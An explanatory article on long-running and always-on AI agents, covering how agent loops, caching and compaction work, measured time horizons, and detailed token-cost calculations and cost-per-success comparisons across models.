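# Long-Running AI Agents: Token Use, the Allocation of Computing Power, and Safety

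## What a long-running agent is and what it runs on

A long-running AI agent is a language model that works on a task for hours or days, or stays on permanently, with little human direction between steps. It uses the same kind of model as a chatbot but differs in the surrounding software, which gives the model tools such as a web browser or a file system, carries out the actions the model chooses, and calls it again with the results. In the second half of 2026, several companies began offering always-on agents to the public. These agents use far more computing power than chatbots do, and it is unclear whether there is enough to run them at the scale their makers plan.

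### From a model to an agent

Language models process text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. A model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces more, one at a time. Its context is everything it reads in a given call, including the user's request, the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it can use only facts that are in the context or that it learned during training.

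An agent is a language model run in a loop. Suppose a manager asks one to find out why a company's travel spending rose last quarter and to write a two-page memo. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model reads the context, which holds the request, a list of the available tools and a record of everything done so far.
2. It writes out an action in a fixed format, say a command to open the expenses folder. Many models write some reasoning first.
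3. The surrounding program carries out the command. The model itself never touches the folder.
4. The program appends the result, here a list of files, to the context and calls the model again.

The agent might open one of the files on the next turn and add up a column on the turn after that. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer instead of an action, or when the program reaches a limit on time, turns or money. A question about one spreadsheet may take four turns, while a software project may take thousands. Each turn lengthens the context that the model reads on the next one.

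Much of the engineering goes into the surrounding program. Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, writing for OpenAI, list some problems developers run into: files produced halfway through a job need storage, large tables take up too much of the prompt, network access creates security holes, and some steps time out and need a retry. Their solution is to give the model a computer environment to work in. This also keeps the context shorter, since a table saved as a file takes up no room in it until the agent opens the file.

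An agent can also start other agents, called subagents. Each subagent receives its own instructions and a fresh, short context, does one part of the job and returns a result. The agent with the travel budget might start twelve subagents, one for each regional office. They can work at the same time, and only their twelve summaries are added to the main agent's context instead of twelve folders of receipts, so the main agent has to rely on the summaries.

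### How the chips produce a reply

Inference is running a trained model to produce output. It has two stages. In prefill, the chips process all the input tokens in parallel. In decode, they generate the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

The two stages strain different parts of the hardware. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a worked example. For simplicity, it assumes that a stage takes as long as the calculations or the movement of data between memory and processor, whichever is slower.

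$$t_{\text{total}} = \max(t_{\text{calculation}},\ t_{\text{data movement}})$$

One example is Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (the numbers set during training), running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so reading every weight once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

Calculation is the main limit on prefill. The processors read the weights once for the whole input, but they have to do calculations for every token in it. For a request of 8,000 tokens, the calculations take about 1 millisecond per user. With a hundred users at once, they take about 100 milliseconds, while data movement still takes about 1 millisecond.

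During decode, the rack reads the weights from memory again for every token it writes. Memory speed limits decode, so the processors are idle much of the time. Providers serve many users in one batch because the users share each pass through the weights. A 1,000-token reply takes about 0.87 seconds for one user and only about 0.92 seconds for a hundred users served together. Providers can also use the idle processors to start the next batch's prefill.

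These are ideal figures. When Epoch AI fitted its calculation to 111 benchmark runs of an earlier Kimi model, the chips reached about 65% of their rated calculating speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The memory figure also reflects time the chips spend communicating with one another.

Decode would be much slower without the KV cache. To write a token, a model needs certain intermediate results, called keys and values, for every token that came before. Prefill computes these results and stores them. Decode reads them back and adds an entry for each new token. A provider can also keep the cache between an agent's turns, so that the next call needs prefill only for whatever the last action added. (Providers usually charge less for input served this way.)

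However, the cache takes up memory in proportion to the length of the context. In the Kimi example, 8,000 tokens need 280 megabytes. At the same rate, 128,000 tokens, the longest context Epoch AI uses to represent agents, would need about 4.5 gigabytes. A hundred agents with contexts that long would need about 450 gigabytes of cache, nearly as much as the model itself, and the rack would have to read all of it for every round of new tokens. The rack can read the weights once for the whole batch, but it generally has to read a separate cache for each agent.

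Long contexts also require more computation, because the model relates each token to all the earlier ones. Epoch AI estimates that adding users to the rack in the example increases its output up to about 870 users when requests are 8,000 tokens long, but only up to about 130 users when they are 25,000 tokens long. An agent with a long history therefore takes up capacity on the rack that could have served several people with short questions.

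The KV cache reduces the computation needed to reuse a long context but does not shorten it, and every model has a maximum context length. Compaction shortens the context. When the context approaches a limit, the program has the model summarize the history, drops the original and continues from the summary. In principle, this lets a run continue indefinitely. However, the context loses whatever the summary omits, and an instruction from the first hour may remain only as a paraphrase. Developers no longer have to build compaction themselves. OpenAI's *Laidiena piezīmes* (2026), the Latvian edition of its release notes, lists a service in public testing since 10 September 2026 in which OpenAI handles compaction and recovery, and an agent's session can continue across turns.

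### Chats, task agents and always-on agents

In a chat, a person sends a message, the model replies, and the person reads the reply before sending another. The model may use a tool or two, but the person sees nearly every step.

A task agent takes an assignment and returns a finished product. OpenAI unveiled one example, ChatGPT Work, on 9 July 2026. According to Reuters (2026), it gathers material from a user's apps and files and turns it into documents, spreadsheets, presentations or websites. Such a run may last minutes or hours, but it eventually ends.

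An always-on agent persists between tasks and can act in the background without a new request. Three products brought the idea to a wide audience in late summer and autumn 2026.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, launched Grok Bot in August. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* distinguishes it from a conventional chatbot by its ability to carry out multi-step tasks and keep working in the background.

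Meta released Muse a few weeks before OpenAI released its competing product. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* cites an estimate that Muse was downloaded about 2.8 million times in its first two weeks. Forlini (2026), in Fortune's *Will compute curtail the personal AI agent push?*, writes that Muse's success convinced the industry that the next step was personal agents that complete tasks proactively.

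OpenAI launched its version, Dots, on 29 September. Each Dot has its own cloud computer with a browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. When a Dot has a task, it can act through the apps its user has connected, and the user can set rules for when it acts alone and when it must ask for approval, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Launches Autonomous AI Dots Agents For ChatGPT Users*. Without a task, a Dot does what OpenAI calls proactive research. It reads through the connected apps, but The Indian Express reports that in this mode it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser or computer. This limits the harm a Dot can do without a task, but reading still uses tokens, and therefore computing power, whether or not the Dot finds anything useful.

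On 2 December OpenAI began opening Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. It also announced a view that shows what a Dot is working on, watching and has finished, and lets the user stop tasks. A Dot can start a separate thread for a job in ChatGPT Work or in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*. An always-on agent can therefore have task agents working under it, and one user request can start several runs.

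### The time horizon

The usual measure of how large a task an agent can manage is the time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in a paper by Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with the relevant expertise on a collection of tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and looked at how a model's success rate falls as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the model succeeds half the time. If a task takes people a time $t$ and the model's horizon is $h$, the curve has the form

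$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how steeply success falls off. When $t = h$, the probability is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, also gives 80% horizons. These are necessarily shorter, because a model succeeds more reliably on easier tasks.

In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of around 110 minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures, from November 2026: horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

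The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With such an error, a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The same proportional increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although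 both are tenfold increases.

The kind of task also matters a good deal. In METR's update, the models did worse on work that calls for judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Figures from everyday work are also lower than the headline figure of 27 hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. At those rates, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is a few hours at most. The comparison is loose because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and the mix of tasks is very different from a fixed test. Success also varied by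 type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. For someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a day's work, results on that kind of work are a better guide than the longest measured horizon.

An agent's time horizon also differs from its running time. The horizon measures a task by the hours of human work it would take. An agent might finish a 27-hour task in one hour, because it writes quickly and can divide the work among subagents. An agent that watches for a cheap flight runs for three months on a task whose hardest step would take a person five minutes. Letting an agent run longer does not by itself let it do harder tasks, and an agent working at its horizon fails half the time.

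Agents' running time has grown quickly. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports that the time agents worked at OpenAI rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour working days per researcher per day. The higher figure is about 46 hours of work a day, which is possible only because the agents run in parallel. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least sixteen.

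Work on this scale needs computing power and human attention, and both are scarce. According to Forlini, Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, told reporters that Dots are "on the compute-heavy side". Chips that are running one agent are not free to run another or to train the next model. Human attention is harder to add than computing power. A researcher with sixteen agents and an eight-hour day has half an hour for each agent to give instructions, answer questions and check the work.

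## Counting the tokens and the cost of one run

AI companies charge developers by the token, with one price for input and a higher price for output. In a short chat, the input is little more than the question, and the output is the answer. In an agent's run, most of the input is history that the model reads again at every step. The cost therefore depends mainly on the number of steps and how much text accumulates, and the model's output is a small part of the total.

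### Total input over a run

Suppose a run starts with $s$ tokens of context and each step adds $g$ tokens, made up of the action the model wrote and the result that came back. The first call reads $s$ tokens, the second reads $s + g$, and the $k$-th reads $s + (k-1)g$. Over $n$ steps the total input is

$$I = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \left[s + (k-1)g\right] = ns + g\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

The first term grows in step with $n$, but the second grows roughly with its square. Take a context that starts at 20,000 tokens and grows by 2,000 per step. A question that takes four steps uses 92,000 input tokens. A run of 100 steps uses

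$$100 \times 20{,}000 + 2{,}000 \times \frac{100 \times 99}{2} = 11{,}900{,}000$$

That is 25 times as many steps and 129 times as many tokens. At 200 steps the total is 43.8 million.

Few of the run's 11.9 million tokens are new text. The agent's context reaches 218,000 tokens by the last of its 100 steps, and the rest of the total comes from rereading parts of that context. If the model writes 500 tokens per step, it outputs 50,000 tokens over the whole run, less than half a percent of the total.

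Real runs don't grow this evenly, since one step may return a single line and the next a whole file. Text that arrives early adds more to the total because the model reads it again at every later step. A 10,000-token file that enters the context at step 10 adds 910,000 input tokens by step 100, while the same file entering at step 90 adds 110,000.

### What caching does to the bill

The cost estimate for the 100-step run uses rates per million tokens of $3 for new input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. Anthropic still charges these rates for its Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 models, according to its document *Prompt caching*.

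Without caching, the input costs $35.70 and the output 75 cents, about $36 in all. With caching, the agent pays the full input price only for the 218,000 new tokens, which cost 65 cents. The other 11.7 million cost $3.50. Including output, the run costs about $5.

The saving is similar in practice. Slides on token efficiency from UT Austin use the token counts from one real Claude run to calculate a cost of $22.97 with caching and $130.68 without it.

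These figures leave out the charge for writing to the cache, which most providers now include in their price lists. Anthropic and OpenAI both set it at 1.25 times the normal input price for the default storage time. It replaces the normal input price and applies once to each new token, so it adds only 16 cents to the run. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* also explains that each token is written to the cache once and then read at the cheaper rate on every later turn.

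The table applies November 2026 list prices, from Anthropic and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, to the same run. Prices are per million tokens, and the cost of the cached run includes the charge for writing to the cache.

| Model | New input | Cache write | Cached input | Output | Run with caching | Run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 | $3.75 | $0.30 | $15 | $5.07 | $36.45 |
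| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $6.52 | $97.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 | $8.85 | $97.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $4.43 | $48.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | $2.21 | $24.30 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $2.50 | $0.10 | $10 | $2.21 | $24.30 |

The table assumes that every model uses the same number of steps and tokens, but in practice these numbers vary between models, so the table can't show which model is cheapest for a given job.

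For agents, the price of cached input has changed more than the headline prices. A cached token used to cost a tenth as much as a new one. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, it now costs a twentieth as much on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 and a fortieth as much on Fable 5.2. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, input and output prices fell by 20%, but the cost of the 100-step run fell by 61%, from $16.91 to $6.52. Repeated input makes up about 69% of the cost at Sonnet 4.6's prices but 36% at Fable 5.2's, so a model that writes at length is now relatively more expensive.

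Some models cost more to use once a request passes a certain size. Anthropic charges five times as much for Claude Haiku 5.5, its cheapest current model, when a request exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. The 100-step run would pass that threshold at step 42.

### Compaction and subagents

Compaction lowers the total. Suppose the program compacts every 25 steps, and the instructions and summary together bring the context back to 20,000 tokens. Each stretch of 25 steps uses 1.1 million input tokens, so the whole run uses 4.4 million instead of 11.9 million. With compaction every $m$ steps, the formula becomes

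$$I = ns + g\,\frac{n(m-1)}{2}$$

This grows in proportion to $n$, so a run twice as long costs about twice as much.

Compaction saves a smaller share of the money than of the tokens, because most of the tokens it removes are cheap cached ones. The summaries also add to the cost, because the model rereads the whole context to write each one, and the shortened context must then be cached as new text. If each summary is 5,000 tokens long, compaction lowers the cost of the run at Sonnet 4.6's prices from $5.07 to about $3.30. At Fable 5.2's prices, it saves only about 30 cents out of $6.52. At prices like Fable 5.2's, the main reasons to compact are the limits on context length and chip memory, which must be weighed against the risk of losing an instruction.

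The cost of compaction also depends on timing. Reading the history costs little if it is still cached when the program requests a summary. After a long break, when the cache has expired, reading the history costs the full input price, so Anthropic warns that compaction is most expensive when a user returns to an old session.

Subagents save tokens for the same reason. Four subagents that each take 25 steps, starting with a fresh context of 20,000 tokens, use 4.4 million input tokens in total. The main agent's steps add to that total, and the saving disappears if the subagents repeat one another's work.

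### How long a cache lasts

The provider deletes a cache after a period without use. By default, Anthropic keeps one for five minutes from the start of the last request that used it, and renewing it this way carries no extra charge. If the model takes four minutes to write a reply, the next request has to start within about a minute of the reply's end. The cache lasts an hour if the developer pays twice the normal input price to write it, instead of 1.25 times. OpenAI guarantees its lower price for at least 30 minutes, or for 12 hours if the developer pays 2.5 times the input price to write the cache. A read extends the 30-minute period but does not restart the 12-hour one.

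A busy agent rarely runs into these limits. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester of AI models, benchmarks hardware with coding runs in which the pauses for tool calls last from under 0.1 seconds to 5 seconds (*AA-AgentPerf Methodology*). The cache can expire when an agent waits twenty minutes for a test to finish or for a person to approve a purchase. At the end of the 100-step run, reading the context costs 7 cents from the cache, or 82 cents if the cache has expired and the provider has to write it again. Ten such waits, spread evenly over the run, would add about $4 to a $5 bill.

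A cache can also become useless before it expires. The provider compares each new request with the stored one from the first token onward, and treats everything after the first difference as new. An agent can therefore add to the end of its context without losing the cache, but changing the instructions at the top means paying full price for everything below them. Anthropic also keeps a separate cache for each model, so switching models halfway through a job means paying full price for the new model to process the whole history. That can cancel part of the saving from switching to a cheaper model.

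### An agent that is only waiting

An always-on agent with no task still wakes up regularly to check whether something has changed. Suppose it wakes every 10 minutes and reads 30,000 tokens of instructions, memory and recent messages. In a 30-day month it wakes 4,320 times and reads

$$4{,}320 \times 30{,}000 = 129.6 \text{ million tokens}$$

At the illustrative prices, this costs about $39 a month if the context is always in the cache and $389 if the cache has always expired. Anthropic's default cache lasts five minutes, so it will always have expired when an agent wakes every 10 minutes. Anthropic's one-hour cache and OpenAI's 30-minute cache would both last long enough. The cache duration setting can thus change the monthly cost by a factor of ten, or by a factor of 40 at Fable 5.2's prices ($26 against $1,037).

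Ten minutes is a short but realistic interval. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)*, a guide to the company's Hermes agent, uses the example of checking a software deployment every 10 minutes. OpenClaw, an open-source always-on agent, defaults to 30 minutes, or an hour for some ways of connecting to Anthropic's models. At 30 minutes, the same agent would read 43 million tokens a month.

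OpenClaw can also use these wake-ups to keep a cache from expiring, which saves money only if the gap is short enough. With a five-minute cache and reads at a tenth of the input price, keeping the cache alive for about an hour costs as much as letting it expire and rewriting it. At Fable 5.2's lower price for reads, the break-even point is about four hours.

The $39 figure assumes that the context stays at 30,000 tokens. If every wake-up added 200 tokens, such as the question "anything new?" and a short reply, the second term of the input formula would dominate. The month's total would reach about 2 billion tokens and cost about $600 with caching. An always-on agent therefore has to compact or discard its history regularly. The Nous Research agent can run on either a heartbeat, which continues the existing conversation with all its context, or a scheduled job, which starts a fresh session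 each time.

### What agents spend in practice

The worked cases use made-up values for the number of steps and the growth of the context. The most detailed study with measured values is *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public software projects, each with tests that show whether a fix works. The models were Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. All of them used the same agent software, OpenHands, which carried the full history forward unchanged at every step. Each model tried each problem four times, for 16,000 runs in total.

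On average, a run used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-turn question about code and 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. Input made up most of the tokens and most of the cost, even with caching. When each step adds a similar number of tokens, the total input grows with the square of the number of steps, although Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential.

They divided Sonnet 4.5's runs into five phases, from setup to final checks. Cached input was the largest cost in every phase, although an output token cost 50 times as much as a cached one. In the one run they traced step by step, the cost of re-reading rose slowly and predictably, while overall costs jumped when the agent opened files, ran tests or wrote something long. At Fable 5.2's prices, where an output token costs 200 times as much as a cached one, cached input might no longer be the largest cost.

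**Variation between runs.** The problem that used the most tokens averaged about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest. The same model could also use very different numbers of tokens on the same problem. Bai and colleagues give two figures for this that seem to conflict. They report that runs on the same task differed by "up to 30×", but also that the longest of four runs, measured in tokens, typically used about twice as many as the shortest.

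The first figure is an extreme, and the second is an average. For each model and problem, they divided the highest cost by the lowest, then averaged these ratios over all 500 problems, so a few extreme cases hardly affect the result. If five problems had a ratio of 30 and the other 495 a ratio of 1.7, the average would still be about 2. They don't report how many problems had ratios close to 30, or whether the figure of 30 compares runs by a single model. The average helps predict the bill for a few hundred runs, while the extreme is a reason to put a hard limit on each run. Four runs per problem will also miss some of the rare, very expensive runs.

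**Spending and success.** Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on each problem by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. Repeated views and edits of the same files were much more common in the expensive runs. Among the models that used the most tokens, about half of all file actions were repeats.

This doesn't prove that the extra tokens were wasted. An agent that makes a mistake early will use more tokens and fail more often, and some of the long runs that succeeded would have failed if cut short. To settle the question, researchers would have to test the same agent with different token limits. But the result does mean that high token use isn't evidence of careful work.

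The models also generally used more tokens on the 100 problems that all eight failed than on the 230 that all eight solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens per problem for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models had no reliable way to recognise a task they could not solve, so they kept exploring, retrying and re-reading.

On average, Kimi K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The models ranked much the same by token use on problems they all solved as on problems they all failed, so the difference comes from how each model works rather than how hard the problems are. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per problem.

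Experts' estimates of how long a problem would take only weakly predicted token use, with a rank correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement. About 7% of the problems that experts rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

The models did no better at predicting their own token use. Bai and colleagues let each agent inspect the code and run commands, then asked it to estimate how many tokens it would need to fix the problem, without fixing it. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, which accounts for only about 15% of the variation. Every model underestimated its use, especially of input tokens. One likely reason is that a model adds up the files it expects to read but leaves out the rereading at each step. In the 100-step run, that mistake would give an estimate of 218,000 tokens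 instead of 11.9 million.

Asking a model for an estimate also costs money. The estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task for GPT-5.2, about a third as much for Sonnet 4.5, and more than twice as much for Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. The estimates may still help to flag unusually expensive jobs, but they are too noisy to use as price quotes.

The study does not cover Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 or any other model of those generations. Its tasks are small by current standards, since experts expected only three of the 500 to take a person more than four hours. Input should still make up a large share of the tokens newer agents use, because the history is sent again at each step. The repeated edits, the failure to stop and the poor predictions are specific to particular models, and may not occur in newer ones.

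### Traces from longer sessions

Two hardware benchmarks contain more recent data on the sizes of real requests. Both replay recorded agent sessions to test how well chips and software serve them.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips and data centres, built the AgentX benchmark from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets*. The 100-step run above is similar, averaging 119,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens per step. At the same illustrative prices, a median AgentX request costs about 5 cents if nearly all of the input is cached and 43 cents if none is.

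Anthropic's price guide gives the example of a one-hour coding session that uses 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens and costs 58 cents on Opus 5.5. The median request in AgentX has almost three times as many input tokens as that entire session. A budget based on the guide's example would therefore be far too small for work like SemiAnalysis's.

The AgentX sessions are not a random sample of agent use, however. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, explain that they come from inside SemiAnalysis itself, and staff chose whether to take part. The selection rules in SemiAnalysis' dataset notes narrow them further:

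- Each session had at least 20 requests. This removes quick questions, whose contexts are short, and raises the median.
- No session had more than 10 subagents running at once, which removes the largest parallel jobs.
- Every session used a recent version of Claude Code. Other agents may load different instructions and compact at different points.
- The firm dropped inputs above 990,000 tokens, along with duplicate requests and some small background calls.

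The median is also a median over requests, so long sessions count for more than short ones. The firm removed all prompts and code for privacy, so nobody can tell from the published data which sessions succeeded. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* makes clear that the benchmark measures how well a system serves agents, not how well the agents work. The traces are good evidence of what heavy users of one coding agent at one firm send to a model. They provide little evidence about an assistant that books travel, and they can't be used to calculate the cost per finished task.

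Requests in Artificial Analysis' benchmark, AA-AgentPerf, are much smaller, with inputs ranging from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and averaging about 27,000. The company created the runs by having three open models fix problems in public code, and it cut the runs off where they would exceed the context length of the models under test. Sessions last up to 200 turns, according to *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026). The sample that hardware makers receive for tuning has 500 runs and 18,997 requests, or about 38 per run. At an average of 27,000 tokens per request, each run has about a million input tokens.

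Part of the fivefold gap between the two benchmarks arises because one removed short sessions and the other shortened long ones. The work also differed. AA-AgentPerf's agents each fixed one problem and stopped, while SemiAnalysis's staff could continue a session for as long as it was useful, with a context of up to a million tokens. Using a single figure for "an agent's request" would hide this difference, which matters even more for estimates of world demand.

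In one AgentX test with 384 sessions at once, Quilici and colleagues found that about 92% of the input came from a cache. The 100-step run assumes 98%. At 92%, it would cost nearly $7 instead of $5.

### Estimating the cost of a run

Neither people nor models predict token use well, so the best way to estimate it is to do a few trial runs on the same kind of task.

1. Run the agent on at least five typical tasks. From the provider's usage records, note the number of model calls $n$, the context at the first call $s$, the context at the last call and the total output $O$. The growth per step $g$ is the difference between the two contexts divided by $n - 1$.
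2. Calculate the total input $I$ with the formula, using the second version if the program compacts its context. Treat each subagent as a separate run and add the results. If the total is far from the one on the bill, the context is growing unevenly, and the bill's figure is the better one to use.
3. Work out how much of the input is new, $F = s + (n-1)g$. For each pause longer than the cache lifetime, move one full context from the cached input to the new input. Compaction also adds some new input each time.
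4. Apply the prices for cache writes, cached input and output:

$$\text{cost} = F\,p_{\text{write}} + (I - F)\,p_{\text{cached}} + O\,p_{\text{output}}$$

5. Add any charges for tools. Anthropic charges $10 per thousand web searches, for example, and 8 cents an hour for running an agent on its own servers.
6. For an always-on agent, add the cost of waking up: the number of wake-ups a month times the context, at the cached price if the interval is shorter than the cache lifetime and at the write price if it is longer.
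7. Divide by the share of runs that succeed, because failed runs cost money too. A $5 run that works half the time costs about $10 per finished task, provided that someone can tell which runs failed.
8. Expect single runs to differ by a factor of two, and set a limit in the agent's software that stops any run at several times the average.

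## Deciding how many tokens a task deserves

Whoever launches an agent makes four choices that affect its cost: which model to use (unless the provider routes requests automatically), how much reasoning to allow, how many agents to run in parallel, and when to stop. The cost of a finished task is a better guide to these choices than the price of a run, because a cheap run that fails may be worth nothing.

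### Cost per success

If someone can spot a failure and start again, the cost per success is $C/p$, the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success. The 100-step run from the price table costs $2.21 on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and $6.52 on Claude Fable 5.2. Fable costs about three times as much per run, but if it finishes a certain job 80% of the time and Sonnet 25% (both rates are invented), a success costs $8.15 with Fable and $8.84 with Sonnet.

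METR (2026), in a July note on measures of ability, recommends counting all costs and not only inference. One large addition is often the time a person spends checking the output. The checker has to look at every attempt, including the failures, and will miss some errors. If a check costs $k$, the checker misses a share $m$ of the failures, and each missed failure does damage worth $L$, then

$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{C + k + (1-p)\,m\,L}{p}$$

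The table adds a 15-minute check at $60 an hour, then assumes that the checker misses one failure in ten and that each miss costs $200.

| Costs included | Sonnet 5.5, 25% success | Fable 5.2, 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | $8.84 | $8.15 |
| Tokens and checking | $68.84 | $26.90 |
| Tokens, checking and missed errors | $128.84 | $31.90 |

Sonnet would match Fable's cost at a 27% success rate if checks were free, but it would need a 64% success rate if each check cost $15. Of the results that passed the check, 23% of Sonnet's would be wrong, compared with 2% of Fable's. A cheap, unreliable model makes the most sense where software can do the checking.

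An agent that costs more in total can cost less per finished task. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 software projects in which they must write code and a computer-checkable proof that it meets its specifications. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting had the highest total cost, $2,865, but it finished 27 projects, at $106 each. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $248 per finished project and Claude Sonnet 5 cost $317. GPT-5.5 at medium effort cost $464, but that figure is very uncertain because it finished only two projects. The costs are also partly estimates, because 223 of the study's 344 runs hit a time limit before reporting their token usage.

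The models' cost ranking reverses if partial work has value. Sonnet 5 cost 50 cents per proved specification and GPT-5.5 at its highest setting cost $1.21, because the weaker agents proved the easy specifications cheaply and left the hard ones unproved. A buyer therefore has to decide what counts as a success before comparing models.

Most work cannot be verified by a proof checker. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a November test of six recent models, among them Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard it expects of employees, so a person would still have to check such work.

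An AI reviewer can do some of the checking, but additional rounds of review bring diminishing returns. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), agents doing command-line tasks reached 62.7% accuracy with one round of review at $0.47 per attempt, 65.6% with two rounds at $0.61, and 66.1% with four rounds at $0.77. The second round cost about $5 per additional success, while the third and fourth together cost about $32 per additional success. Four reviewers working at the same time did nearly as well as four rounds but cost only $0.62 per attempt, because the agent revised its work once instead of after each review. For one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, a second round lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.3%.

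### Whether to try again

The formula $C/p$ holds for repeated attempts at one task with a fixed chance of success. It gives too low a figure for a mixed batch, because the easy tasks succeed early and most retries go to hard ones. In an example from *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026), an agent succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the rest. The first attempt finishes half of all the tasks. Nine tenths of the remaining tasks are hard, so the second attempt succeeds only 18% of the time.

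Huang then used recorded runs of GPT-5 on 500 programming problems to calculate how much each extra attempt would help. Each retry started with no information about the earlier failure.

| Attempts allowed | Problems solved | Average cost per solution | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

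The last column should guide the decision. If a solution is worth $5, the operator should stop after two attempts because the third and fourth each cost more than they return, even though the average for four attempts is only $1.32.

Retries can work better when the agent learns something from the failure. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested this by letting models resubmit answers within a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, resubmission raised scores by 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 when it did not. The benefit was smaller on programming problems, and they found no significant benefit on the other three benchmarks.

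### When more tokens help

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) made an early case for using many tokens. It describes a system in which a lead agent plans the research and starts subagents that search in parallel. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90%. Anthropic also analysed results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

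The 80% figure is a correlation, and it applies to search, where reading more pages directly raises the chance of finding the answer. On coding problems, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off as token use rose. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for multi-agent systems because fewer of its parts can be done independently. Switching to Sonnet 4 also improved results more than doubling the token budget of Sonnet 3.7 did.

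Anthropic's agents used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. Bai and colleagues measured a multiple of 1,200 for coding agents, so a multiple measured on one kind of work is not a safe guide to another.

McFadyen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison. They tested six models from 2025 and early 2026 on five benchmarks, with budgets well above the usual ones. They also compared one long run with ten independent runs that together had the same budget.

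| Benchmark | Usual and larger budget, in tokens | Gain, in percentage points | Solved by one long run | Solved by at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
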